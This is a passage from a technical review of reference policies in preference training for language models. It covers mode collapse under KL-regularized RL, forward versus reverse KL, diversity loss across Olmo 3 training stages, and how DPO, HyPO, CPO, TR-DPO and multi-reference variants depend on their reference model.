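| Training | Score from a separate reward model | Distinct responses out of ten | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO, the method MARA modifies | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
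| MARA with forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The standard error on the count of distinct responses is about 0.25, so only the forward-KL version has a clear lead. None of the trained models recovered the semantic diversity of the original.

The gains were also modest in drug discovery. With 10,000 reward evaluations, MARA found 6,834 unique high-scoring molecules on one task, compared with 6,569 for the established method REINVENT. On a second task, MARA found 5,635 and REINVENT 5,433, but at a different setting of the reward scale REINVENT found more, 5,544 to 5,353.

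### Collapse that the optimum does not predict

The collapse in the 1-or-2 experiment was more severe than the theory requires. Both numbers earned the same reward, so the optimum would have kept the base model's ratio between them. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on the path of training. In their idealized model of reward maximization, the odds between two outcomes change at the rate

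d/dt log(p_A / p_B) = p_A · a_A − p_B · a_B

where p is an outcome's current probability and a is its reward minus the policy's current average. This is the same rule that favored common responses in Huang and colleagues' example.

In the example with two correct answers, the average reward starts at 0.10, so a is 0.90 for both. A's update is 0.081 and B's is 0.009, even though the answers are equally good. If we treat all the wrong answers as one outcome and follow the equation until accuracy reaches 99%, the odds of A over B grow from 9:1 to about 240:1.

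Sinha and colleagues argue that KL regularization does not change this, but their equation covers only the reward term. With a KL penalty, the optimum is still 9 to 1, and the penalty pushes the policy back toward that ratio. The push is weak when β is small, which could explain why the runs in the 1-or-2 experiment stayed collapsed.

One remedy divides each reward by the fraction of sampled responses that reached the same outcome. If nine of ten responses give A, one gives B, and each has a reward of 1, the adjusted reward is about 1.1 for each A and 10 for the B. The probabilities of the outcomes then settle in proportion to their original rewards. On a two-dimensional grid with several equally good regions, GRPO put most of its probability on one region, while the corrected version covered them all and cut the distance from the target distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. The method requires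 a rule for when two responses count as the same outcome, which is easy to define for numerical answers but hard for essays.

### Why forward KL does not restore lost diversity

The usual penalty, D(π ‖ π_ref), is the reverse KL divergence. Many researchers expect forward KL, which swaps the two policies, to preserve diversity. GX-Chen and colleagues trace this expectation to simple models. A single bell curve cannot match a distribution with two peaks, so it settles on one peak under reverse KL and spreads over both under forward KL. A flexible model can match both peaks under either divergence.

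Forward KL also changes the optimum. Setting the derivative of the objective to the same constant Λ for every response gives r(y) + β · π_ref(y)/π(y) = Λ, and therefore

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is larger than the highest reward and makes the probabilities sum to 1. Two responses with equal rewards have the same denominator, so they keep the reference's ratio here too. In the running example at β = 0.1, A gets 82%, B gets 9%, and wrong answers keep the other 9%.

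Forward KL softens the effect of unequal rewards, but it cannot make a rare correct answer as likely as an equally rewarded common one. For two responses that the reference makes equally likely, a reward gap of 0.1 at β = 0.01 makes the higher-reward response about 20 times as likely as the other under forward KL, compared with 22,000 times under reverse KL. At β = 0.001, the forward KL ratio rises to about 200. This partial benefit may help reconcile the theory with *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which argues that a better choice of divergence can counter the loss of diversity in reasoning models.

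### Majority views

Collapse can also turn a modest majority preference into near-unanimity. Suppose a fraction p of people prefer response A to response B. For an ideally trained Bradley–Terry reward model, exp(r_A) and exp(r_B) are in the ratio p to 1 − p. Slocum and colleagues substitute this into the KL-regularized optimum, which RLHF and DPO share:

π(A) ∝ π_ref(A) · p^(1/β) and π(B) ∝ π_ref(B) · (1 − p)^(1/β)

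If 80% of people prefer A, β is 0.1 and the reference is evenly split, the trained policy's odds in favor of A are 4¹⁰ to one, or about a million to one. If the reference instead gave the minority's choice 90% of the probability, the odds would still be about 117,000 to one. The reference matters much more at β = 1. With an evenly split reference, the trained policy then chooses A 80% of the time, matching the share of people who prefer it. With a reference that already gives A 90%, it chooses A 97% of the time.

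Slocum and colleagues propose Soft Preference Learning, which splits the KL penalty into two parts. One part is the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. The other is its cross-entropy with the reference, which is high when the policy gives responses that the reference finds unlikely. With weight α on the entropy and β on the cross-entropy, the optimum becomes

π(A) ∝ π_ref(A)^(β/α) · p^(1/α)

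Ordinary RLHF sets α equal to β. A larger α reduces both kinds of collapse because it flattens the reference as well as the preferences. If α is twice β, two equally rewarded answers with odds of 9 to 1 under the reference end up with odds of 3 to 1. But the same flattening also raises the odds of poor responses that were rare under the reference.

In tests on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the method gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity than raising DPO's sampling temperature, the usual way to make outputs more random. This held for all nine pairings of three quality measures with three diversity measures. On hard grade-school math problems, it beat standard DPO by 10% when both had 128 attempts per problem, and it matched DPO's 128-attempt result with only 84. Standard DPO did better on easy and medium problems. On multiple-choice questions, DPO made the model's confidence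 a worse guide to its accuracy, and a larger α corrected this with little change in accuracy.

Setting α to 1 would in theory reproduce the population's preferences exactly, but Slocum and colleagues found that intermediate values worked best. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in one of their datasets, and much of this disagreement was probably random error. Amplifying the majority's preferences to some degree then filters out these errors, as a vote does.

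### Which training stage loses diversity?

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on 15 tasks. They sampled 16 responses per prompt and measured diversity by variety of wording, distance in meaning, logical disagreement, and the effective number of different responses.

The checkpoints come from three training lines that share a base model. The Think and Instruct lines each go through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example responses, and then through DPO and reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero line applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The table shows changes in semantic diversity as a percentage of the base model's.

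| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93% |

The Think line lost most of its diversity before preference training began, probably because its examples came from only two teacher models. Across tasks, the effective number of different responses fell from about 3.4 in the base model to 1.8 in the final Think and Instruct models. Variety of wording held steady or rose, so a count of distinct phrases would not have shown this loss. Turning off the Think models' written reasoning didn't restore diversity.

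Some of the lost diversity consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct responses, 83% of the loss remained for following precise instructions and 57–64% for mathematics, but under 10% remained on one of two code-writing benchmarks. RL-Zero kept its diversity partly because its models remained unreliable. They got 50–61% of grade-school math problems right on the first try, compared with 93% for the final Think model.

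If developers used the Think model after SFT as the reference for the next stage, they would anchor training to a policy that had already lost 62% of the base model's semantic diversity. The theory predicts that the KL penalty would preserve this narrowing among equally rewarded answers. The Olmo results can't confirm the prediction, because the reinforcement learning stage used no KL penalty. The Think line regained a little diversity in that stage, which Karouzos and colleagues attribute partly to the missing penalty, but the Instruct line lost some even though it had no penalty either.

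DPO removed much less diversity from the Think line, which already had little, than from the other line. The starting model may explain part of this difference, but the two lines also used different preference data.

### Can fine-tuning bring diversity back?

A model that has lost diversity can regain some of it. Olmo's developers trained the Instruct line from the Think model after SFT, using data from more sources, and this recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity.

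Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, achieved a fuller recovery with human data. They asked four models survey questions on behalf of different demographic groups, then divided the rate at which two independent answers from a model would match by the rate for two real people. A ratio of 1 means the model is as diverse as the population. Three models started with median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. After fine-tuning on about 3,000 human answers, all four models were within 10% of 1 on all three surveys.

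More fine-tuning data did not always help. The model that began closest to human diversity first became much narrower, with a ratio of 2.22 on one survey, and recovered only with more data. On programming problems, two of the four models started out writing more varied solutions than people did, and fine-tuning made them less varied. The method needs a sample from the distribution that developers want to match, which is easier to find for survey answers than for open-ended advice.

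Fine-tuning can also reduce a model's ability to express a view on request. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained three models toward one side of cultural-value questions, such as individualism over collectivism. The favored side soon dominated the models' default answers. With further training, the models became worse at taking the other side when instructed to. A weaker KL penalty made this loss larger in both RLHF and DPO.

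In most of these failures, the models could no longer recognize which answer matched the requested view. Training them only to recognize the matching answer restored much of the lost ability and left their default answers mostly unchanged. This suggests that a collapsed reference may retain views that its ordinary samples don't show, and that developers could prompt for them if the model still follows such instructions.

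Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to change the defaults directly. Developers specify how often each view should appear, and training maximizes reward while keeping the policy close to those frequencies. In theory, this changes only the balance between views, and the distribution of responses within each view stays the same as in the RLHF optimum.

### When the reference is almost certain

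None of these language-model experiments replaced a diverse KL anchor with a collapsed one while holding everything else fixed. GX-Chen and colleagues changed the rewards and β, Slocum and colleagues changed the entropy weight, and the fine-tuning studies changed the model itself but did not then use the changed model as an anchor. Their conclusions about a collapsed reference therefore rest on the formula for the optimum.

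A direct test comes from robotics. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied references that predict an expert's action as a bell curve with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀. Neural networks trained on demonstrations often became almost certain in unfamiliar situations, where they should have been least certain. For an action a, the reference's contribution to the gradient has size

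β · |a − μ₀| / σ₀²

Making σ₀ ten times smaller therefore makes the pull toward the reference's mean a hundred times stronger, even if that mean is a bad guess. Rudner and colleagues isolated the effect of the reference's certainty in simulated movement tasks by keeping the mean fixed and changing only the variance. They found that collapsed variance makes training slow and unstable and leads to worse policies. Training with a reference that was less certain farther from the demonstrations avoided the problem and outperformed existing methods.

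The explosion does not carry over directly to language models, which choose from a fixed list of tokens. The penalty on a token depends on the logarithm of its reference probability, so making that probability 10,000 times smaller adds only 9.2β to the penalty. A nearly deterministic reference would still pull a language model toward the reference's most likely response, but the pull would grow far more slowly than it does for a robot.

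## What does direct preference optimization learn relative to its reference?

DPO has the same theoretical optimum as RLHF, but it uses the reference policy as a baseline for each preference pair. It measures how much more strongly the policy favors the chosen response over the rejected one than the reference does. A policy can therefore improve substantially on this measure and still give the rejected response the higher probability.

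### From the RLHF optimum to the DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the optimum of the KL-regularized objective, in which the policy equals the reference reweighted by exp(r/β). Solving that formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β · log Z(x)

The last term cancels when DPO compares two responses to the same prompt. This leaves the *implicit reward*, which is β times the log of the ratio of the policy's probability of a response to the reference's.

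Let y₊ be the chosen response and y₋ the rejected one. The policy margin is

Δ = log π(y₊ | x) − log π(y₋ | x)

and the reference margin, Δ_ref, is the same gap under the reference.

The implicit rewards of the two responses differ by β(Δ − Δ_ref), so the predicted probability that people prefer the chosen response is σ(β(Δ − Δ_ref)). DPO minimizes the average over all pairs of

L = −log σ(β(Δ − Δ_ref))

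RLHF trains its reward model with the same loss, but uses a separate network instead of the implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO loses no generality by using the implicit reward. For a given reference, any reward function that fits the Bradley–Terry model is equivalent to the implicit reward of some policy. In principle, then, DPO can represent the same preferences whatever the reference, but the reference determines which policy represents them.

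The gradient of the loss shows what each pair does to the policy:

∇L = −β · σ(−β(Δ − Δ_ref)) · [∇log π(y₊ | x) − ∇log π(y₋ | x)]

Training moves against this gradient and so favors the chosen response over the rejected one. The reference does not appear in the bracket because its probabilities are constants. It affects only the weight σ(−β(Δ − Δ_ref)), which lies between 0 and 1 and scales the pair's effect on the update. This weight is the probability, under the implicit reward, that people would prefer the rejected response.

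If training starts from the reference, Δ initially equals Δ_ref on every pair, so every pair has a weight of 0.5 whether or not the reference ranks the two responses correctly. The weights differ only once the policy changes. They also matter for stability, since Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of the loss without them could make the model's output degenerate.

### Better than the reference, or better than the rejected response?

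A policy identical to the reference has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, on every pair. The loss falls below this when the policy margin exceeds the reference margin. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes DPO as testing whether the policy raises the odds of the chosen response above those the reference gave it.

Two measures of success are *reward accuracy*, the share of pairs on which Δ is greater than Δ_ref, and *ranking accuracy*, the share on which Δ is greater than 0. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) shows that a loss of 0.6 or less on a pair guarantees a correct ranking if the reference already ranks that pair correctly.

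A pessimistic pair, on which the reference margin is negative, has no such guarantee. With β at 0.1 and a reference margin of −20, the policy gives the two responses equal probability only when the loss on that pair falls to 0.13. With a reference margin of −50, the loss has to fall to 0.007.

Margins of this size are common because the log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the reference margins of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, had a standard deviation of about 47 on a standard preference dataset.

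A negative margin can come from a difference in length rather than from the reference favoring worse answers. Chen and colleagues note that chosen responses are usually longer, and every extra token lowers a response's probability. If each extra token lowers the log-probability by about 1, a chosen response that is 20 tokens longer has a margin of about −20 even when both responses have the same average log-probability per token. For Zephyr 7B, an open model trained with DPO, dividing each response's log-probability by its length raised ranking accuracy from 42% to 54% on one dataset.

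### Why the training signal fades early

*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* uses the term "premature satisfaction" for the weakening signal on pessimistic pairs. Suppose β is 1, the reference margin is −3 and the policy margin has risen to −1. The policy still prefers the rejected response, but its margin is 2 above the reference margin, so the pair's weight is only σ(−2), or 0.119. A loss that ignored the reference would give the pair a weight of σ(1), or 0.731.

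β determines how quickly the weight fades. At the more common value of 0.1, the same pair would have a weight of 0.45, close to its starting value of 0.5. But real margins are much larger. A pair whose margin has moved from −50 to −20 has a weight of only 0.047 at β = 0.1.

This can slow training down considerably. If a pair's margin rises at a speed proportional to the pair's weight, then at β = 0.1 a margin that starts at −50 takes about 18 times as long to reach zero as one that starts at −20. This simple model leaves out updates from other pairs, which also move the margin in a real network.

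Whether the fading is premature depends on how many people prefer the chosen response. In the example with a weight of 0.119, the implicit reward predicts that 88% of people do. If that is the true share, the policy has already reached the RLHF optimum. If nearly everyone prefers the chosen response, the policy should keep changing, but the small weight slows it.

### Where the optimum lies

For a preference pair, the earlier formula for two responses at the RLHF optimum gives an optimal policy margin of

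Δ* = Δ_ref + (r₊ − r₋) / β

where r₊ and r₋ are the rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. Suppose the reference margin is −20 and the reward gap is 1, which means that 73% of people prefer the chosen response. At β = 0.1, the optimal margin is −20 + 10 = −10. Training has made the odds of the chosen response 22,000 times better, and it is still 22,000 times less likely than the rejected one. At β = 0.01, the optimal margin is −20 + 100 = +80. The optimal policy switches its preference at β = 0.05.

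Chen and colleagues used this relationship to calculate the ranking accuracy that perfect training would produce. For Zephyr 7B on the validation set of AlpacaFarm, a preference dataset, that accuracy was between 90% and 100% depending on β, with a median of 99%. The model's actual accuracy was 42%, so the optimum explains only a small part of its ranking errors. Some of the gap reflects poor generalization, because Zephyr's developers trained it on another dataset, but Chen and colleagues also found that DPO rarely reverses the reference's ranking during training.

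### What a smaller β changes

In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) trained a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B with several values of β on about 64,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored the responses. They measured both kinds of accuracy on unseen pairs and tested the models on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares its own answers to about 800 instructions with a model's answers. The scores are length-adjusted win rates.

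| β | Reward accuracy | Ranking accuracy | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0.500 | 0.435 | 7.57 |
| 0.1 | 0.718 | 0.495 | 14.03 |
| 0.05 | 0.744 | 0.513 | 13.29 |
| 0.02 | 0.746 | 0.544 | 16.06 |
| 0.01 | 0.751 | 0.605 | 16.25 |
| 0.005 | 0.766 | 0.704 | 12.36 |

Reward accuracy, the share of pairs on which the policy improves on the reference, hardly depends on β, while ranking accuracy rises by about 21 percentage points as β falls from 0.1 to 0.005. As the formula for the optimum predicts, the same preference corresponds to a larger shift in the margin when β is smaller, so the margin crosses zero for more pairs.

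Beyond a point, better ranking did not produce better answers. The model with the highest ranking accuracy had the lowest AlpacaEval 2 score of the DPO-trained models in the table. A second model, Tulu 2 7B, did best at β = 0.02. At β = 0.005 its output degenerated, even though it ranked 68% of pairs correctly. Chen and colleagues similarly found that ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, then moved in opposite directions once the policy was far from the reference.

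One reason is that ranking accuracy compares two fixed responses, and the policy has almost no chance of producing either word for word. Liu and colleagues also found that as β fell, the models drastically changed the probabilities of a small set of tokens. The token that ends a response lost the most probability, and the outputs became longer. The penalty applies to whole responses, so it does little to prevent extreme changes to single tokens.

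### Clipping the reference margin

A better reference reduces the number of pessimistic pairs, but not by much. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* compares three versions of Llama-3-8B as references on UltraFeedback. About 45% of the pairs were pessimistic even under the strongest version, which had already been trained on preferences with SimPO, a method that uses no reference.

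The proposed remedy, HyPO, keeps the reference only on pairs that it ranks correctly. It replaces Δ − Δ_ref in the DPO loss with

Δ − max(0, Δ_ref)

Clipping changes nothing for a pair with a reference margin of +5. For the pair with a reference margin of −3 and a policy margin of −1, it raises the weight from 0.119 to 0.731. In the simple model of training speed above, a pair that starts at a margin of −50 reaches zero about 25 times sooner with clipping, and a pair that starts at −20 about three times sooner.

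A controlled comparison trained HyPO and DPO from the same starting model, with the same data and training settings. After training, the HyPO policy agreed with the labels on 60.4% of evaluation pairs and the DPO policy on 55.9%. On AlpacaEval 2, a judge preferred HyPO's answers to DPO's 55.9% of the time. The two runs took almost the same amount of time. HyPO shows larger gains in other benchmark results, but those also involve a stronger reference and an extra margin, so this comparison best isolates the effect of clipping. However, each method was run only once, and the HyPO policy still ranked about 40% of the pairs in the wrong order.

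Clipping changes the optimum as well as the speed of learning. For the pair with a reference margin of −20 at β = 0.1, suppose the data contain many people's judgments and 73% favor the chosen response. DPO's optimal margin is then −10, while HyPO's is about +6.5. The clipped margins also may not correspond to any single reference policy. If a reference gives margins of −5 for response A over B, +5 for B over C and 0 for A over C, the first two add up to the third, as they must for any set of probabilities. Clipping changes the margins to 0, 5 and 0, which no longer add up.

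*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) adds a third response to each preference pair, which the reference model generates by always picking the most likely token. The loss penalizes this response only while the policy prefers the rejected response to the chosen one.

### Are DPO and RLHF equivalent only for a good reference?

Yang and colleagues argue that pessimistic pairs break the equivalence between the two methods. According to their theorem, DPO and RLHF optimize the same objective if and only if, on every pair,

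Δ_ref > −(r₊ − r₋) / β

The RLHF-optimal policy prefers the chosen response only under this condition. A reference margin of −20 violates it when the reward gap is 1 and β is 0.1. They argue that DPO can then get stuck with a policy margin above the reference margin but below zero, where the loss keeps falling although the policy still prefers the rejected response.

They found that 45.5% of pairs violated the condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. This figure depends heavily on the scale of the rewards. In their data, the reward gap divided by β averaged only 0.20, so the average gap was 0.02. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of that size means people prefer the chosen response just 50.5% of the time. With gaps so small, the violation rate is close to the share of pessimistic pairs. If the margins followed a bell curve with the same spread and every reward gap were 1, the rate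 would be about 37% at β = 0.1 and about 1% at β = 0.01.

Computing the DPO loss for a single pair shows another problem with the theorem. Suppose the earlier pair, with its reference margin of −20, has 73% of recorded judgments favoring the chosen response. The average loss is 0.582 at a policy margin of −10 and 0.665 at a policy margin of 0. The minimum is at −10, which is also RLHF's optimum. Both methods favor the response that most people rejected, so violating the theorem's condition does not make them differ here.

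The same holds for any reference margin. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) proves that under the Bradley–Terry model the gradient of the DPO loss is zero at the RLHF optimum, but notes that this point need not be the global optimum. But the loss is convex in the policy margins, so if the policy can set those margins freely, a point where the gradient with respect to them is zero is the unique global minimum.

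Yang and colleagues reach a different conclusion because the two halves of their proof treat the labels differently. They use Bradley–Terry probabilities, in which some people prefer each response, to show that the methods agree when the condition holds. But they count only judgments in favor of the chosen response when showing that the methods disagree if the condition fails. With these one-sided labels, a larger policy margin always lowers the DPO loss, so no finite margin minimizes it.

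But the same is true of pairs that satisfy the condition. If the reference margin is +20, the RLHF optimum at β = 0.1 is +30, but with one-sided labels, raising the policy margin from +30 to +40 still cuts the DPO loss from 0.31 to 0.13. Whatever the reference prefers, DPO and RLHF agree when the labels occur in Bradley–Terry proportions and differ when the labels are one-sided.

The main question may therefore be whether developers want the RLHF optimum. Yang and colleagues themselves describe a policy that makes the rejected response more likely than the chosen one as RLHF's optimal trade-off between reward and closeness to the reference. A developer who always wants the majority's choice to be more likely needs a different objective, a smaller β or another reference, but one who thinks the reference margin mostly reflects length may not object to an optimal margin of −10.

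### One label per pair

Real preference data rarely include the proportion of raters who prefer each response, which the equivalence needs. As Chen and colleagues point out, most datasets have a single rater for each pair or publish only the majority's choice. The DPO loss is the same for a response chosen by one rater as for one that every rater would choose, even though other raters might disagree with that single vote.

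If a model could fit every such pair separately and train forever, its policy margins would grow without limit and the reference margin would stop mattering. Zhao describes IPO, a variant of DPO that prevents this by giving Δ − Δ_ref a finite target. The target is still relative to the reference, so with a target of 10, a pair whose margin starts at −20 ends at −10.

Practical training falls between these extremes. It usually lasts one to three passes over the data, and conflicting labels on similar pairs partly average out because the model fits them all with the same parameters. The early fading of the gradient therefore matters more than the theorem suggests. Training may end before a pessimistic pair's policy margin reaches zero, which leaves the pair in the wrong order.

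The equivalence needs two further conditions. The comparisons must cover all the responses, since DPO learns nothing directly about a response that appears in no pair, and the policy must be flexible enough to represent the optimum. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that when it isn't, DPO finds the achievable implicit reward that best predicts people's preferences, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. Collecting more comparisons of some pairs can therefore change the policy even if people's preferences stay the same. The reference also affects the result, because it determines which implicit rewards a limited policy can achieve.

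### What happens with a deliberately spoiled reference

Yang and colleagues also tested their argument by deliberately making references worse. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of a preference dataset. They then trained on the remaining pairs with the correct labels, using the fine-tuned model as both the starting point and the reference.

They compared DPO with their own method, constrained preference optimization (CPO). CPO adds a reward for favoring the chosen response to the RLHF objective. In the loss, this becomes an extra margin that the policy has to clear:

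β(Δ − Δ_ref) − γ · [1/π_ref(y₊ | x) + 1/π_ref(y₋ | x)]

where γ sets the strength of the correction. The inverse probability of a whole response is astronomically large, so the formula is workable only if the probabilities are rescaled, for instance to an average per token.

The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The judge changed between experiments because its provider had withdrawn the older model.

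| Reference | Judge | Pairs violating the condition | DPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Older GPT-4 | 45.5% | 25.1 | 26.6 |
| Clean | GPT-4.1 | 45.5% | No score | 34.0 |
| Spoiled with 20% of the data | GPT-4.1 | 52.9% | 17.2 | 27.6 |
| Spoiled with 30% | GPT-4.1 | 56.8% | 15.5 | 27.4 |
| Spoiled with 40% | GPT-4.1 | 60.0% | 16.0 | 24.3 |

DPO scored 8 to 12 points below CPO with every spoiled reference, but only 1.5 points below it with a clean reference and the older judge. This supports the claim that a correction to the loss can help when the reference is bad. However, DPO scored slightly higher with the most heavily spoiled reference than with the middle one. The size of DPO's drop from the clean reference is uncertain because the judge also changed, and CPO's clean score was 7 points higher under GPT-4.1 than under the older judge.

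CPO scored 6 to 10 points lower with a spoiled reference than with a clean one under the same judge, though Yang and colleagues call it robust to a spoiled reference.

The experiment also changed more than the reference, because training started from the spoiled model. DPO therefore had to repair a damaged policy while learning from a bad reference. Heavier spoiling also left fewer pairs for preference training. The smallest dose raised the share of violating pairs by only about 7 percentage points, which seems too little to explain DPO's low score by itself. Training the clean model against a spoiled reference would show how much of the harm came from the reference.

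Yang and colleagues also tested plain clipping of the reference margin, the same rule as HyPO's, with a clean reference. It scored 23.9, compared with 34.0 for CPO, so CPO's advantage must come from more than removing negative reference margins. Without a DPO score from the same judge, the result does not show whether clipping helped in their setup, so the controlled comparison with HyPO is better evidence on that point.

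### When the reference is right and the label is wrong

All these corrections assume the label is correct. If a rater picked the worse response by mistake, a pessimistic reference correctly favors the rejected response, and the fading gradient limits how much the model learns from the mistake. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* acknowledges that HyPO may amplify such errors, because it pushes hardest on the pairs where the reference and label conflict. Yang and colleagues likewise warn that CPO may amplify biases in the preference data.

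How serious this is depends on how accurately the reference ranks responses. Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong, and the reference makes mistakes independently of the raters. If the reference ranks half of all pairs correctly, its disagreement with a label carries no information about whether the label is wrong, so 20% of the pessimistic pairs have a wrong label, the same as in the whole dataset. If it ranks 70% correctly, the share of pessimistic pairs with a wrong label is 37%. At 90%, it is 69%, and a method that overrides the reference on these pairs would mostly enforce wrong labels.

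The references in these experiments were close to the first case. Liu and colleagues used a Mistral model whose rankings matched only 43.5% of the labels before DPO, no doubt partly because total log-probability favors short responses. With references like this, overriding a negative margin probably loses little useful information. The objection is stronger for short factual answers, where length matters less and a capable reference may identify the correct answer more reliably than the rater does.

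## Which reference policy should preference training use, if any?

DPO's derivation works for any reference policy, so it doesn't settle which model developers should use. Most of the proposed alternatives keep the loss and change only the number it subtracts. For each preference pair they minimize

L = −log σ(β(Δ − b))

where Δ is the policy margin and b is a baseline margin from one of these sources:

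| Reference | Baseline margin b | Does b change during training? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | Margin under the model before preference training | No |
| Stronger model | Margin under a more capable model | No |
| Moving reference | Margin under a recent copy of the policy | Yes |
| Several references | Margin under a combination of models | No |
| Mixture | Partly the starting checkpoint's margin, partly a constant | No |
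| Guiding reference | Margin under a model already trained on the same pairs | No |
| None | Zero or a constant | No |

The starting checkpoint is the usual choice, since every developer already has it. When b is fixed, developers can compute it once for each pair and then remove the reference from memory. *SimPO* (2024) notes that DPO would then need no more memory than a method without a reference, although standard implementations don't do this.

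### A stronger model

If the reference is not the starting checkpoint, pairs no longer all begin with a weight of 0.5. Suppose the starting model has a margin of −20 on a pair and a stronger model has a margin of +10. With the stronger model as the reference and β at 0.1, the pair's initial weight is σ(3), or 0.95. If the stronger model's margin were −50, the weight would be 0.05.

In 2024, Liu and colleagues tried two stronger references on the same 7-billion-parameter models they had used to study β. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, each at the best β.

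| Trained model | Before DPO | Own checkpoint as reference | Mistral-7B-Instruct as reference | Llama-3-70B-Instruct as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 7.57 | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tulu 2 7B | 8.50 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

The Llama reference is much stronger than the other, scoring 34.40 against 20.55. It helped Tulu 2, which is built on Llama 2, but not Mistral, so Liu and colleagues concluded that a stronger reference helps only when it resembles the trained model.

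Four pairings are weak evidence for that rule. Tulu's gain was only 0.7 points, and Mistral's scores with the Llama reference varied between 9.6 and 15.4 as β changed, without a clear pattern. The best Mistral result was also slightly below its reference's score, so some of the gain may come from imitating a better model.

The best β rose from 0.01 or 0.02 to 1 with a suitable stronger reference, probably because training needs to increase the margin less when the reference margin is already high.

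### A reference that follows the policy

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, update the reference during training, a method they call TR-DPO (for "trust region"). The soft update moves the reference's parameters toward the policy's at every step:

θ_ref ← α·θ + (1 − α)·θ_ref

where θ stands for the policy's parameters and α is between 0 and 1. The hard update simply copies the policy every τ steps:

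θ_ref ← θ

Gorbatovski and colleagues want to counter the fading training signal. When a pair's margin has risen from −50 to −20, a hard update sets the reference margin to −20 as well, which returns the pair's weight to 0.5. DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, which shifts probability to text outside the data. Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that training struggles to reverse this shift once the pairs' weights have faded.

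Updating the reference too often can make the trained policy worse, because the reference then barely restrains it. In summarization tests with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, a GPT-4 judge preferred ordinary DPO to TR-DPO with hard updates every 64 steps by 60% to 30%, with the rest ties. With updates every 512 steps, the judge preferred TR-DPO by 47% to 42%. But updates every 32 steps worked well for Llama 3, so the right interval depends on the setup.

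With α fixed at 0.6 and τ at 512, TR-DPO won eight of twelve comparisons with DPO across three model sizes, two tasks and both update rules. It lost both summarization comparisons at 12 billion parameters. The AlpacaEval 2 results look stronger. On a version of Llama-3-8B fine-tuned from the base model, the length-adjusted score rose from 18.2 with DPO to 27.3 with soft updates and 27.7 with hard updates. But Gorbatovski and colleagues took the DPO score from *SimPO*. A later comparison put DPO at 24.3 and TR-DPO at 31.8, a smaller but still large gap.

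The moving reference let the policy drift further from its starting point, but at the same KL divergence from that point, GPT-4 rated TR-DPO's answers higher on qualities such as helpfulness and coherence. However, Ackermann and colleagues found no consistent benefit from a moving reference in DPO in their summarization tests.

### Several references at once

Developers can also penalize divergence from several models π₁, …, π_K, with weights w_k that add up to 1:

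J(π) = E_π[r(x, y)] − β · Σ w_k · D(π ‖ π_k)

*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) derives the exact optimum, in which a weighted geometric mean replaces the single reference:

π*(y | x) ∝ π₁(y | x)^(w₁) · … · π_K(y | x)^(w_K) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

For DPO, this makes b the weighted average of the models' margins. For example, two equally weighted references with margins of −20 and +10 give a baseline of −5.

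The experiments use an earlier approximation. Le, Tran and colleagues, in *Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, combine the references into

π̃(y | x) = 1 / Σ [w_k / π_k(y | x)]

This combined reference is a harmonic mean of the two models' probabilities, which behaves very differently from a geometric mean on whole responses. If two equally weighted models give a response log-probabilities of −200 and −240, the geometric mean has a log-probability of −220 and the harmonic mean about −239. The harmonic mean stays close to the probability from whichever model rates the response less likely.

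To keep training stable, Le and colleagues clip each additional model's log-probability to a range around the starting checkpoint's value. At their settings, the range is about 5% either way for a typical pair, so if the starting checkpoint gives −200, a value of −240 becomes −210. They also give more weight to models with larger absolute margins, even though a large margin may only reflect a difference in length.

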